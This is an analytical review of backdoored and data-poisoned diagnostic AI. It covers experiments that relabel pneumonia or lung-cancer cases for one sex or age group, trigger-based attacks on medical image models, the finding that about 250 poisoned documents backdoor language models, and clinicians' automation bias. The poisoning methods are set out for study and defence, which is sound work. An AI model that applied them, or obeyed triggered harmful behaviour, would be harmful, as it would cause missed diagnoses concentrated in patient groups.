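# Clinical harms from backdoored diagnostic AI

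## Backdoored diagnostic models and the harm attributed to them

A diagnostic model is software that takes in data about a patient, most often a medical image, and returns a finding, such as that a scan probably shows a bleed. A backdoored diagnostic model works correctly for most patients but gives a chosen wrong answer whenever its input meets a hidden condition that somebody trained into it. Security researchers have been building backdoors into image-recognition systems in the laboratory since the late 2010s. In medicine, the particular worry is that the hidden condition might track a group of patients, so that the software would miss that group's tumours, fractures and haemorrhages while working well for everybody else.

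Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe that worry in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a threat analysis in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. They expect such failures to deepen health disparities and to get past hospitals' quality checks. The damage a wrong output can do depends heavily on what the software is used for.

### The jobs a model does in a clinic

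A model that checks head CT scans for bleeding receives the images as grids of numbers and computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how closely they resemble the scans with bleeds in its training data. If the score passes a threshold, the software flags the scan. Some models also outline the suspicious region. Other diagnostic models take in laboratory values or the text of a patient's record, and language models return written advice instead of a score.

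The most modest use of a diagnostic model is to order the reading queue. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Product Classification* database describes prioritisation software for lesions as a device that helps to sort time-sensitive images for review. Under this definition, the software passes on nothing from its analysis except that sorting and an alert. A radiologist still reads every scan, so when the software misses a bleed, the result is a delay while the scan waits its ordinary turn.

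Software that marks findings has more influence. Vara, a Berlin company that makes AI for breast screening, describes the oldest kind, computer-aided detection, as a tool that marks a region for the radiologist without judging how suspicious it is. New products of this type still appear. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced FDA clearance for one that locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). When such a tool misses a tumour, the radiologist gets an unmarked image and has to find the tumour unaided.

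Breast screening has gone further in handing the reading itself to AI. European programmes read every mammogram twice, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* explains, and AI can now do one of the two readings. Vara says its software received a European certificate as an independent second reader on 15 October 2025. In September 2026 the company obtained another certificate, which lets the software report exams it classes as clearly normal with no radiologist reading them, while at least one radiologist reads all the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara calls this a world first for screening mammograms. It also says around 97% of mammograms turn out normal, so the number that no radiologist reads could be large. A cancer in an exam wrongly classed as clearly normal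 may stay undiscovered until the woman's next screening round or her first symptoms.

A single product can do several of these jobs. Grand Challenge's register entry for *Vara*, based on vendor information as of March 2025, lists changing the order of the worklist, suggesting a report, checking for missed exams after the radiologist has finished, and AI-only diagnosis. A hidden fault in the underlying model could therefore affect both the first reading and the later check meant to catch its errors.

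Treatment advice comes mostly from language models, which give recommendations where an imaging model would give a yes or a no. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, researchers adapted BioGPT, a language model for biomedical text, with 65,000 de-identified Mayo Clinic notes on breast cancer patients. They then tested attacks on it using questions about patients' plans of care. This was a laboratory exercise, and no patient received the advice.

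### Backdoors, triggers and missed cases

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that sets it off. The trigger can be a small mark in the corner of an image, a phrase in a record or, most importantly here, a trait of the patient. The affected group is the patients whose cases set off the wrong behaviour, whether or not anyone chose them on purpose.

Attackers usually create backdoors through data poisoning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines this as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Label poisoning is a narrower kind that changes the recorded diagnoses but not the images. NIST also lists attacks through a model's parameters or source code.

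Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model correctly identifies. The false negative rate is the share it misses, so the two add up to 100%. Suppose a hospital network takes 50,000 head CT scans a year, 10% of them show a bleed, and its model has a sensitivity of 95%. A backdoor, when present, makes the model miss half of the bleeds in the affected group, which makes up 8% of patients and has bleeds at the same rate as everyone else.

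| Scans that show a bleed | Number | Flagged | Missed | Sensitivity | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other patients | 4,600 | 4,370 | 230 | 95% | 5% |
| Affected group, no backdoor | 400 | 380 | 20 | 95% | 5% |
| Affected group, with backdoor | 400 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| Whole network, with backdoor | 5,000 | 4,570 | 430 | 91.4% | 8.6% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, misses within the group rise tenfold, but the network's overall sensitivity falls by only 3.6 percentage points because the group is small.

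### Three things that look like a backdoor

The table doesn't show why the model missed 200 bleeds. Several causes other than a backdoor could produce the same row, and they require different remedies.

One is an altered input at the time of use, which security researchers call evasion. NIST describes it as modifying the samples given to a finished model, often so slightly that a human cannot see the change. Somebody tampers with the scan on its way to the software, but the model itself is sound and would get the right answer from an untouched copy. In the language-model version, an attacker hides instructions in the text the model processes. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, a report from a radiology congress, contrasts such hidden instructions with data poisoning, which is slower because it has to pass through training first.

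The distinction between evasion and backdoor attacks is not always clear. NIST defines a backdoor attack as one that adds a pattern to the poisoned training samples and then adds it again to the input at the time of use. It calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the input. A trigger made of a patient's own traits does not fit that definition, because the patient already has the trigger and nobody has to alter the scan. That would make an attack on a patient group easier to carry out than a standard backdoor attack, since the attacker needs no access to the hospital after training. However, a successful experiment with a mark added to the scan does not show whether a model can learn to respond to traits as diffuse as age or ancestry.

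Ordinary bias can make a model do worse for a group without any attacker, if the training data included few patients from that group or gave them less reliable diagnoses. The model's counts could then match the backdoor row exactly. Openly documented medical formulas have also harmed whole groups. Abtahi and colleagues cite the race-based estimate of kidney function, which delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades until its removal in 2022. The practical difference is that more and better data from the neglected group is the natural remedy for bias, whereas a backdoor can survive later rounds of training on clean data.

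Drift is a decline in a model's performance that occurs when conditions no longer match its training data. If a hospital buys new scanners or begins to serve different patients, a model can get worse even though nobody has changed it. Manufacturers watch for this. Vara's monitoring system, for example, tracks changes in mammography hardware at each site, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Timing can separate drift from a backdoor only if the backdoor was there from the first day. Some hospitals may retrain their models on new data, and in one scenario that Abtahi and colleagues describe, the poison enters that way. The failure would then begin partway through the model's working life, as drift does. They also concede that legitimate changes in medical practice and technology can resemble poisoning.

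### The claim and its standing

Abtahi and colleagues write that backdoored imaging systems might fail to flag aggressive tumours, miss fractures or haemorrhages in specific demographic groups, or systematically misdiagnose patients. They call these "errors that exacerbate health care disparities while evading standard quality monitoring". They also write that a backdoored language model that advises on treatment may recommend inappropriate drugs, too little pain relief for certain groups, or unnecessary procedures.

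The word "might" applies to the missed tumours and fractures but not to the worsened disparities or the evasion of monitoring, which are presented as though they followed from the misses. Each is a separate empirical question, and a hospital that checks its model's results by patient group could well notice the problem.

The reasoning behind the evasion claim is nonetheless sensible. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, an earlier preprint of the analysis, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025) found that standard premarket checks concentrate on aggregate accuracy. Later monitoring typically follows outcomes across the whole population. A failure confined to a small group barely changes either measure. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a review, makes the same point about AI in general. Poisoning aimed at a subset affects few test cases,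 so it is harder to detect in testing than poisoning that degrades a model overall. Abtahi and colleagues add that, in medicine, some groups already receive later diagnoses than others, so a new gap that resembles the old one may prompt no investigation.

In their leading example, an insider slips a few hundred poisoned images into a very large training set, and a radiology model in a hospital network begins to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. The errors look like known disparities, and the cause is discovered only years later, in a retrospective study of outcomes. In the preprint, the example spans three years and results in hundreds of late diagnoses. The journal version keeps the example but omits both figures.

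The paper labels its eight attack scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents" and grades its confidence in each. None is graded "high", which would mean direct support from empirical studies relevant to health care. Five are graded "medium", meaning support from analogous studies in related domains, and three are graded "low". The scenario closest to the central claim, a pneumonia model that fails for particular demographic groups, is graded "medium", and the two attack studies supporting it are general papers on backdoors in neural networks.

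The group-linked trigger has the weakest support. Abtahi and colleagues state that triggers can correlate with protected characteristics, and cite a 2022 modelling study by Gichoya and colleagues in The Lancet Digital Health on AI recognition of patients' race in medical images. The study is relevant because a model can respond to a trait only if it can detect that trait in its input. But Gichoya and colleagues did not carry out an attack or train a model to fail for one race.

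The projected harm also depends on an attack having succeeded. According to the preprint, the researchers combined success rates from published attacks with clinical data, such as survival statistics by time of diagnosis. They chose assumptions meant to keep the estimates low, such as that the trigger affects only some patients and that other safeguards catch some of the errors. These assumptions don't address how likely a successful attack is. The journal article's closing claim that the question is "not if data poisoning will occur in clinical AI, but when" therefore goes well beyond what the scenarios can support.

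Abtahi was more careful in an interview with his university, Karolinska Institutet, for *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026). When asked whether he was suggesting that such attacks were happening in health care now, he said no. He said the cases were hypothetical and the aim was to strengthen safeguards before real incidents occur.

### Whether any real case is known

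A few searches of news coverage, the web and PubMed (the main index of medical research) found no confirmed case of a backdoored diagnostic model in clinical use up to December 2026. The searches did not cover the databases where a case might first appear, such as MAUDE (the FDA's collection of medical device reports) or the AI Incident Database.

AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes a similar incident, in which chest X-rays were manipulated at a hospital trust in the east of England in May 2026. It names no trust, vendor or author, and a search found no confirmation, so it does not count as a known case. Even if the account is accurate, it describes altered inputs fed to an uncompromised model, which is evasion rather than a backdoor.

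It is hard to judge how much the absence of reported cases proves. If a backdoor's errors look like bias, hospitals would record a real case as bias, and the public record would look much as it does now. This is a reason to treat the absence of reports as weak evidence of safety, but not to think that hidden cases exist.

### From output to harm

Because there is no case to study, each step of the claim has to be supported separately. Suppose a patient in the affected group arrives at the hypothetical hospital network with a small brain bleed. First, the model must give the wrong output because of a trait the patient shares with the group. Security experiments can test this step. Second, someone must act on that output. A radiologist who reads the scan promptly and sees the bleed prevents the harm, but whether that happens depends on the software's role and on how much the lack of an alert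 influences the radiologist. Third, the missed or late diagnosis must change what happens to the patient, which is more likely if the bleed is growing than if it would have resolved untreated.

A disparity arises only if the same sequence recurs across the group often enough to leave its members measurably worse off than other patients with the same condition. Meanwhile, the hospital must fail to notice the problem, or notice it and settle on the wrong explanation. Later detection means more harm, because each month that the model stays in use adds more affected patients.

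## What experiments have shown about failures confined to one patient group

Researchers have trained diagnostic models that fail mainly for one sex or age group. In the clearest case, they changed recorded diagnoses without adding a mark to any image, so the patient's anatomy served as the trigger. They did not test for failures by race.

### Pneumonia relabelled in one group at a time

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) used 26,684 chest X-rays that the Radiological Society of North America had released for a pneumonia-detection contest. Each X-ray's label recorded whether it showed the cloudy patches that pneumonia typically causes. The researchers changed some of the pneumonia labels in one patient group to "no finding" and trained an ordinary image classifier on the altered data. They then tested it on 5,520 X-rays that kept their original labels.

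They repeated this for 17 groups: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age band. For each group, they tried changing 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its pneumonia labels.

As more labels changed, the model generally missed more pneumonia in the targeted group. Kulkarni and colleagues summarise this effect in a vulnerability score, which measures how quickly a group's false negative rate diverges from the rate for all patients. A positive score means the group fares worse. Women scored 3.91 when targeted and men 3.59. Among the age bands, patients up to 20 scored highest, at 3.85, and those aged 40 to 60 lowest, at 0.94. There were too few patients over 80 for reliable results.

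These scores can't be converted into a number of missed pneumonias, but an appendix gives some sense of scale. When half of the pneumonia labels for patients aged up to 20 were changed, the group's false negative rate was still 4 percentage points below that of the whole test set. When three quarters were changed, it was 5 points above. Neither gap was statistically significant, although the rise in the group's own rate was. The group's false negative rate had started below average, so a comparison with the average would have shown little until most of its pneumonia labels were wrong.

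By "undetectable" in their paper's subtitle, Kulkarni and colleagues mean only that an attack worsens a group's results while overall performance holds up. They found the failure by calculating false negative rates separately for each group. They did not try any method of finding poisoned data, and ready-made tools for this are scarce in health care, according to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026).

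As in the hospital network example, a failure confined to one group affects overall performance less when the group is small. Patients aged 20 or under supplied 6% of the training images, and women supplied 44%. If pneumonia cases were split in the same proportions, a 10-point rise in the false negative rate would add 0.6 points to the overall rate if it affected only the younger patients and 4.4 points if it affected only women.

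### Who else the failure reached

The damage often spread to similar patients. When the researchers targeted patients aged 60 to 80, results also worsened for those aged 40 to 60. Relabelling the pneumonias of males up to 20 raised the score for females of that age almost as much (2.45, against 3.16 for the males). Relabelling the young females' pneumonias instead harmed the young males (1.99) and had little effect on the females (-0.18). The training data held only about 430 images of females in that age group, and the model had probably learned to respond to young chests in general.

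The negative scores for men don't show that men were unharmed. Whenever women scored 3.91, men scored exactly -3.91, which the researchers interpreted as high selectivity. But the scores compare each sex's rate with the overall rate, which is an average of the two, so if one sex is above it, the other must be below.

The failures also appeared when Kulkarni and colleagues tested the same models on two outside collections, CheXpert (191,023 X-rays after exclusions) and MIMIC (230,711). Women still scored above 3 in both when targeted, and patients aged 60 to 80 scored 2.45 and 2.41, close to the original 2.54. If commercial software were trained on a poisoned dataset, it could therefore affect patients at hospitals that contributed nothing to that dataset. The effect on the youngest age group disappeared, but neither outside collection includes children.

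The paper gives mixed evidence on whether smaller patient groups are easier targets. On two alternative versions of the vulnerability score, smaller groups were much more vulnerable, with rank correlations of -0.87 and -0.89 between score and group size. On the version the researchers chose for their main results, there was no significant relationship. With two other network designs, patients up to 20 were the most vulnerable age band, but the more vulnerable sex differed between designs.

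### Lung cancer in one sex

Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, ran a similar test on lung cancer, the disease in Abtahi and colleagues' leading example. They took CT scans from the US National Lung Screening Trial and used an existing model to convert each into a list of 1,408 numbers. A simple classifier, trained on 10,299 patients, then predicted from those numbers whether a patient would have lung cancer within one or two years.

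In one experiment, researchers flipped up to 100% of the cancer labels for one sex. As they flipped a larger share of men's labels, the difference in sensitivity between the sexes approached 1, the value at which a model finds every cancer in one sex and none in the other.

That result probably overstates what an attacker could do without being noticed. Zheng and colleagues describe flipping labels without saying that they limited this to patients who had cancer. If they also flipped the labels of healthy men, the high rates meant that most of those men were labelled as having cancer. A model trained on such data would raise so many false alarms that a screening clinic would notice quickly.

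Zheng and colleagues also tried a defence, which showed that the attack depends on the model being able to recognise the targeted group easily. A simple classifier could tell a patient's sex from the original 1,408 numbers with 99.4% accuracy. They transformed the numbers so that this accuracy fell to 64.7%, then repeated the attack. The difference in sensitivity never exceeded 0.046, so the model no longer failed for one group alone.

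Models can also recognise race in medical images, so a failure linked to race is plausible. Zheng and colleagues did not test race, and Kulkarni and colleagues left it, along with ethnicity and insurance status, to future work. The two papers share an author, so they are not fully independent evidence.

### Deaths predicted from hospital records

Hospital records may state patient traits that an image model would have to infer. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, attacked four models that predict whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. The models used the first 48 hours of each patient's record, from a public database covering 38,597 patients at a Boston hospital. The trigger was a pattern of missing measurements, so an attacker would have to alter the record again when the model was in use.

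Poisoning 2% of the training records made all four models do worse than guessing on records that carried the trigger, but lowered their performance on ordinary records by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest model, poisoning 0.4% was enough for the attack to succeed 98% of the time.

One part of the study targeted patients weighing over 80 kg. At first, the models failed for lighter patients as well. The failure became concentrated in the heavier group only when a more elaborate version of the attack also controlled what the models learned about everyone else. *BadFair* (2024) describes the same spillover between groups in text models outside medicine.

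Even the elaborate version of the attack worked unevenly. Joe and colleagues tried both to make models predict death for patients who survived and to make them predict survival for patients who died. The second is closer to a missed diagnosis, and two of the four models attacked this way still did better than chance for the heavier patients. Poisoning 5% of the records to hide deaths also worsened the models' ordinary results, because only 13.5% of the training records were deaths and the attack left too few correctly labeled ones to learn from. The same shortage could limit attacks on models for rare diseases.

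### Triggers added to the image

In most of the recent imaging experiments, someone has to add the trigger to the scan. Luo and Shu (2026) combined an added trigger with the patient's sex in *Anchoring Bias*. They poisoned 10% of the training data for models that answer questions about images. The attack was meant to make the models call women's skin lesions melanoma and report an enlarged heart on men's chest X-rays when the trigger was present.

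In the main skin experiment, the trigger cut accuracy from 84% to 11% for women and from 76% to 60% for men, although the attack was meant to affect only women. The skin attack produces false alarms, so a woman with a harmless mole might have an unneeded biopsy. It was not designed to hide cancer. The chest X-ray model was right only about 35% of the time even without the trigger, so that experiment is weak evidence about software a hospital would buy.

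Luo and Shu then trained the skin model further on images from other parts of the body, much as a hospital might adapt a downloaded model. After two rounds, the trigger still produced a gap of 28 to 33 points between the sexes. The gaps from two earlier attacks started larger but shrank to between 6 and 10 points. Without the trigger, the model was now over 95% accurate and the sexes differed by less than 1.5 points. The main results compare attacked models only with one another, so they don't show how much the attack reduced ordinary accuracy.

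There are two reasons for caution about this persistence. First, the researchers report poisoning 10% of the data "at each stage". If this includes the later rounds, continued poisoning would have helped the backdoor persist. Second, the same model's gap between the sexes peaked at only about 7 points on skin images from a different patient population.

Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) report higher success rates in *BAPLe++*, but they did not target a patient group. They attacked four models trained on medical images paired with text, using three datasets for each. The attack takes place when a user adapts the model to a new task with a few examples. In this scenario, the attacker runs the adaptation, perhaps as an outside service, and can later alter the scans.

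| Model | Images | Triggered images given the chosen wrong answer | Change in ordinary accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | Chest X-rays | 99.1–99.6% | -11.3 to +0.7 |
| BioMedCLIP | Chest X-rays | 99.6–100% | -0.2 to +5.4 |
| PLIP | Tissue slides | 96.4–98.2% | -3.0 to +2.3 |
| QuiltNet | Tissue slides | 82.0–95.5% | -1.9 to -0.3 |

A routine accuracy check might well catch the loss of 11.3 points. In the other eleven tests the loss was 3 points or less. The figures for unpoisoned models come from an earlier study, so some of the small changes may reflect differences between the two set-ups.

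*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) attacked models that are meant to show which parts of an image led to each answer. One of these models classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with 85% accuracy, and the backdoor changed its answer from benign to malignant. The attack could leave the original explanation in place or produce a misleading one, so a doctor who checked the highlighted areas might not see why the answer had changed. The backdoor in *BadToken* (2025) added false treatment advice to descriptions of chest X-rays, with a 98% success rate on 50 test images.

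These experiments leave little doubt that medical imaging models can learn a hidden rule and otherwise work more or less normally. They are weaker evidence that a backdoor could harm a whole patient group. An attacker could add the trigger only to scans of patients from one group, so the model would not need to recognise the group. But the attacker would need lasting access to the hospital's imaging systems, and anyone with that access could tamper with scans in simpler ways.

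### The claim that a few hundred samples suffice

The danger depends partly on how much data an attacker must change. Abtahi and colleagues write that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI systems "regardless of total dataset size". Their leading example relies on this claim, since it has about 250 poisoned images in a training set of a million.

They support the claim with a table of success rates for different kinds of model, but several rows cite sources that match them poorly. The row on convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition, gives radiology and pathology as the application and reports 70–95% success with 100 to 500 poisoned samples. It cites BadNets, a general 2019 paper on backdoors in neural networks. The row lists the test data as variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, which are collections of everyday photographs, and "some medical imaging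 datasets" that it does not name.

The next row covers vision transformers and cites a 2018 paper on attacking neural networks. Vision transformers date from 2020, so that paper cannot be the source of the row's figures.

A third row covers language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, used for "clinical documentation and diagnosis". It cites a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues, who attacked T5, a general-purpose text model. The range of model sizes matches a different study, by Souly and colleagues, which Abtahi and colleagues cite elsewhere. The table also cites a supplement with more references, so the claim may have more support than its main citations provide. Still, the imaging figures should not be read as measurements on radiology software.

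In the medical tests that Khan and colleagues present, BadNets succeeded on 15% to 100% of triggered images, depending on the model and dataset, a much wider range than 70–95%. Those tests adapted existing models with a few examples, so results could differ for models trained from scratch.

An attack can also work with fewer than 100 poisoned samples. Khan and colleagues used 32 images per class and poisoned 5% of them, or one or two per class. Their attack needed so few because the attacker ran the training, so the number of samples is not very informative unless we also know what else the attacker controls.

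### What 250 documents did to language models

The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger phrase.

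The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This matters because producing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, while obeying a harmful request is closer to giving a plausible wrong answer.

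Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours and do not know whether more complex ones need more data. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that commercial models later go through. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

### Whether the result carries over to scans

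The finding can apply to diagnostic imaging only if image classifiers behave like language models in this respect. None of the imaging experiments above kept the number of poisoned images fixed while increasing the number of clean ones. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on adapting language models didn't vary the mix of clean and poisoned data either.

The poisoned behaviour would also have to survive any later training. Luo and Shu's results suggest whether it does depends on the attack, since two of the three they tested faded considerably after two rounds.

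A bigger difficulty is that a patient's age or sex, unlike a rare phrase, also occurs in clean data. Abtahi and colleagues attribute the effect of a small number of poisoned samples to repetition. If a model goes through its training data three to five times, it processes 250 poisoned samples a total of 750 to 1,250 times, however much clean data there is. This explanation makes sense for a trigger that never occurs in clean data, because no clean example counteracts the poisoned ones. But if the trigger is being female, every correctly labelled scan of a woman with the disease trains the model against the backdoor, so more clean data should weaken the attack.

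Kulkarni and colleagues' results fit this reasoning, since the harm grew with the share of a group's pneumonia labels that they changed. They don't report how many pneumonia cases each group had. If one in five X-rays showed pneumonia, changing three quarters of the pneumonia labels would have meant changing about 160 for patients aged 20 or younger and about 1,200 for women. A few hundred changed labels might therefore be enough to harm a small group in a small dataset but far too few to harm a large one.

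If the hypothetical hospital network trained a model on one year of head CT scans, the affected group would contribute 400 scans with bleeds, and relabelling 250 of them would corrupt 62% of the group's positive cases. In a training set of a million scans with the same mix of patients, the group would contribute 8,000 scans with bleeds. Relabelling 250 of those would corrupt about 3%, which is below the lowest nonzero rate that Kulkarni and colleagues tested. An attacker would have to relabel 4,000 scans to corrupt half of the group's positive cases.

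An attacker who can also alter the images could, for example, add a distinctive mark that clean scans never contain. The text result is then more likely to carry over, but the attacker has to get the mark onto patients' scans once the model is in use. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario that combines the small number of samples used in one kind of attack with the trigger used in the other, a feature that occurs naturally across a whole patient group. Neither the language-model experiments nor the imaging experiments have shown the two together.

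## How a wrong output becomes a wrong clinical decision

Researchers have studied how clinicians react to a false "normal" by showing them deliberately wrong output in experiments and by examining how they handled the ordinary mistakes of real software. None of these studies involved a backdoor, but clinicians see the output and not its cause, so they should react to a backdoor's errors in much the same way.

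### What a false "normal" does in each role

If the software only sorts the reading queue, a false "normal" delays the reading of the scan. A radiologist needs roughly 8 to 14 minutes to read a brain CT, but emergency departments take 5.9 hours on average from ordering the scan to the final report, according to earlier research cited in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova et al., 2025). Much of the difference is waiting time, which an alert shortens. A scan with a missed bleed may even wait slightly longer than it would without the software, because radiologists read flagged scans first.

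The delay may be short for patients whom staff already treat as emergencies. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial at four stroke centres. Clot removal started about 11 minutes sooner when the centres used group messaging together with software that detected blocked brain arteries.

When software that marks findings leaves an image unmarked, the radiologist may search it less carefully. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested nine radiologists with software that detects bulges in the brain's arteries. Many of them trusted that the manufacturer had tuned it for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss.

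In breast screening, AI can take the place of one of the two human readers. If the AI then gives a false "normal", only one person is left to find the tumour. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of Google's software on 115,973 NHS mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7%, against 54.1% for the AI. When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, cancer detection rose by 17.7%. Women in a group affected by a backdoor could miss out on that gain and would also have lost the second human reader.

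Some products check scans after the radiologist has finished. A false "normal" can't affect the first reading, so affected patients lose only the corrections that a working check would have prompted. In the Moscow hospitals that Khoruzhaya and colleagues studied, radiologists missed 12 of 1,101 bleeds, and the software detected all 12. The loss from a failed check may therefore be small for bleeds.

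The most serious case is an exam that no human reads, because the false "normal" is then the final decision. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examined what would happen if AI ruled out some mammograms without a human reading. The AI ruled out 223 cancers. In ordinary care, radiologists had recalled 141 of these patients for more tests and missed the other 82. The AI also left 66 cancers that radiologists had originally missed for human reading, and radiologists might find some of those when they read the exams again.

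Those 223 were ordinary errors, which tend to involve cancers that are hard to see. A backdoor triggered by the patient's age or sex would not specifically affect the difficult tumours, so human readers would probably have caught a larger share of the cancers it hides.

### Experiments with false "normal" results

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own reading or other evidence contradicts it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested for it using made-up results presented as an AI's. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. They did this four times, at least a month apart, first without the results and then with three sets of them. The results were correct for 78 X-rays,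 but four cancers were labelled "normal" and eight healthy patients "abnormal".

Without AI, the radiologists missed the four cancers 2.7% of the time. When the AI wrongly called these cases "normal", they missed them 20.7% to 33.0% of the time. The false-alarm rate on the eight healthy patients also rose, from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

The range reflects how the researchers presented the results. Misses were highest when they told the radiologists that the AI's answer would stay in the patient's file. The rate was 26.7% when the researchers said they would not save the answer, though that difference could be due to chance. Misses were lowest when the supposed AI also drew a box around the suspicious area on X-rays it called abnormal. The four cancers the AI missed had no boxes, so Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on other X-rays and left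 them more attention for these four. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice may also have helped.

The study was small. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly guessed its purpose, which left five radiologists reading four cancers each, or 20 cancer readings per session. The highest miss rate therefore amounts to six or seven readings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. The radiologists may also have missed so few cancers unaided because they were very cautious, as they often wanted a CT for healthy patients.

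Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, found a similar gap with commercial software. Ten NHS breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 mammograms where the software missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second with AI, down from 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's view that readers missed lesions because they searched less. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain so many extra misses. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

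Bernstein and colleagues cite an older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues that had a comparable result, although in that experiment one group of readers used the software and a different group worked without it.

| Study | Cases the software called normal | Missed unaided | Missed with the software | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | 4 lung cancers on X-rays | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% | 18.0–30.3 |
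| Taib and colleagues | 14 breast cancers | 29% | 61% | 32 |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Breast cancers | 54% | 79% | 25 |

AI can also make readers more likely to call any scan normal. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, pairs of radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23 out of 379. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 67% to 86%. The researchers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it probably made the radiologists less willing to recall any woman for more tests.

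A warning that the model is unsure does not always stop clinicians from following a wrong output. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists examine 115 slides of throat biopsies. AI support raised their sensitivity for invasive cancer from 82.7% to 88.8%. But in five readings, a pathologist who had recognised a cancer unaided missed it when shown a wrong AI prediction. The display labelled those predictions as low-confidence, and the less experienced pathologists followed them anyway. A backdoored model might give even less warning, because it was trained to treat the wrong answer as correct.

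### How much experience protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
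|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drops are striking, but they do not measure how many more cancers were missed because of the AI. As Diagnostic Imaging points out, the radiologists never read the mammograms without AI, so nobody knows how they would have rated those 12 unaided. A wrong rating is also not always a missed cancer, because it could be too high or off by only one category.

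Kim and colleagues found a clearer benefit from experience, but only for false alarms. Inexperienced readers confidently dismissed 63% of the AI's false aneurysms when reading without it and 23% when they saw its marks. Very experienced readers dismissed 63% both times. In Taib and colleagues' study, experienced readers' median specificity on false-alarm cases rose from 21% to 39% with AI, but the same readers missed far more cancers when the software had not marked them. Experience seems to protect better against a wrong mark than against a missing one, perhaps because a mark gives the reader something to check.

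### Errors that follow the patient's traits

A backdoor aimed at a patient group would produce errors that depend on who the patient is. The nearest experiment is reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model and others with predictions from deliberately biased models. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

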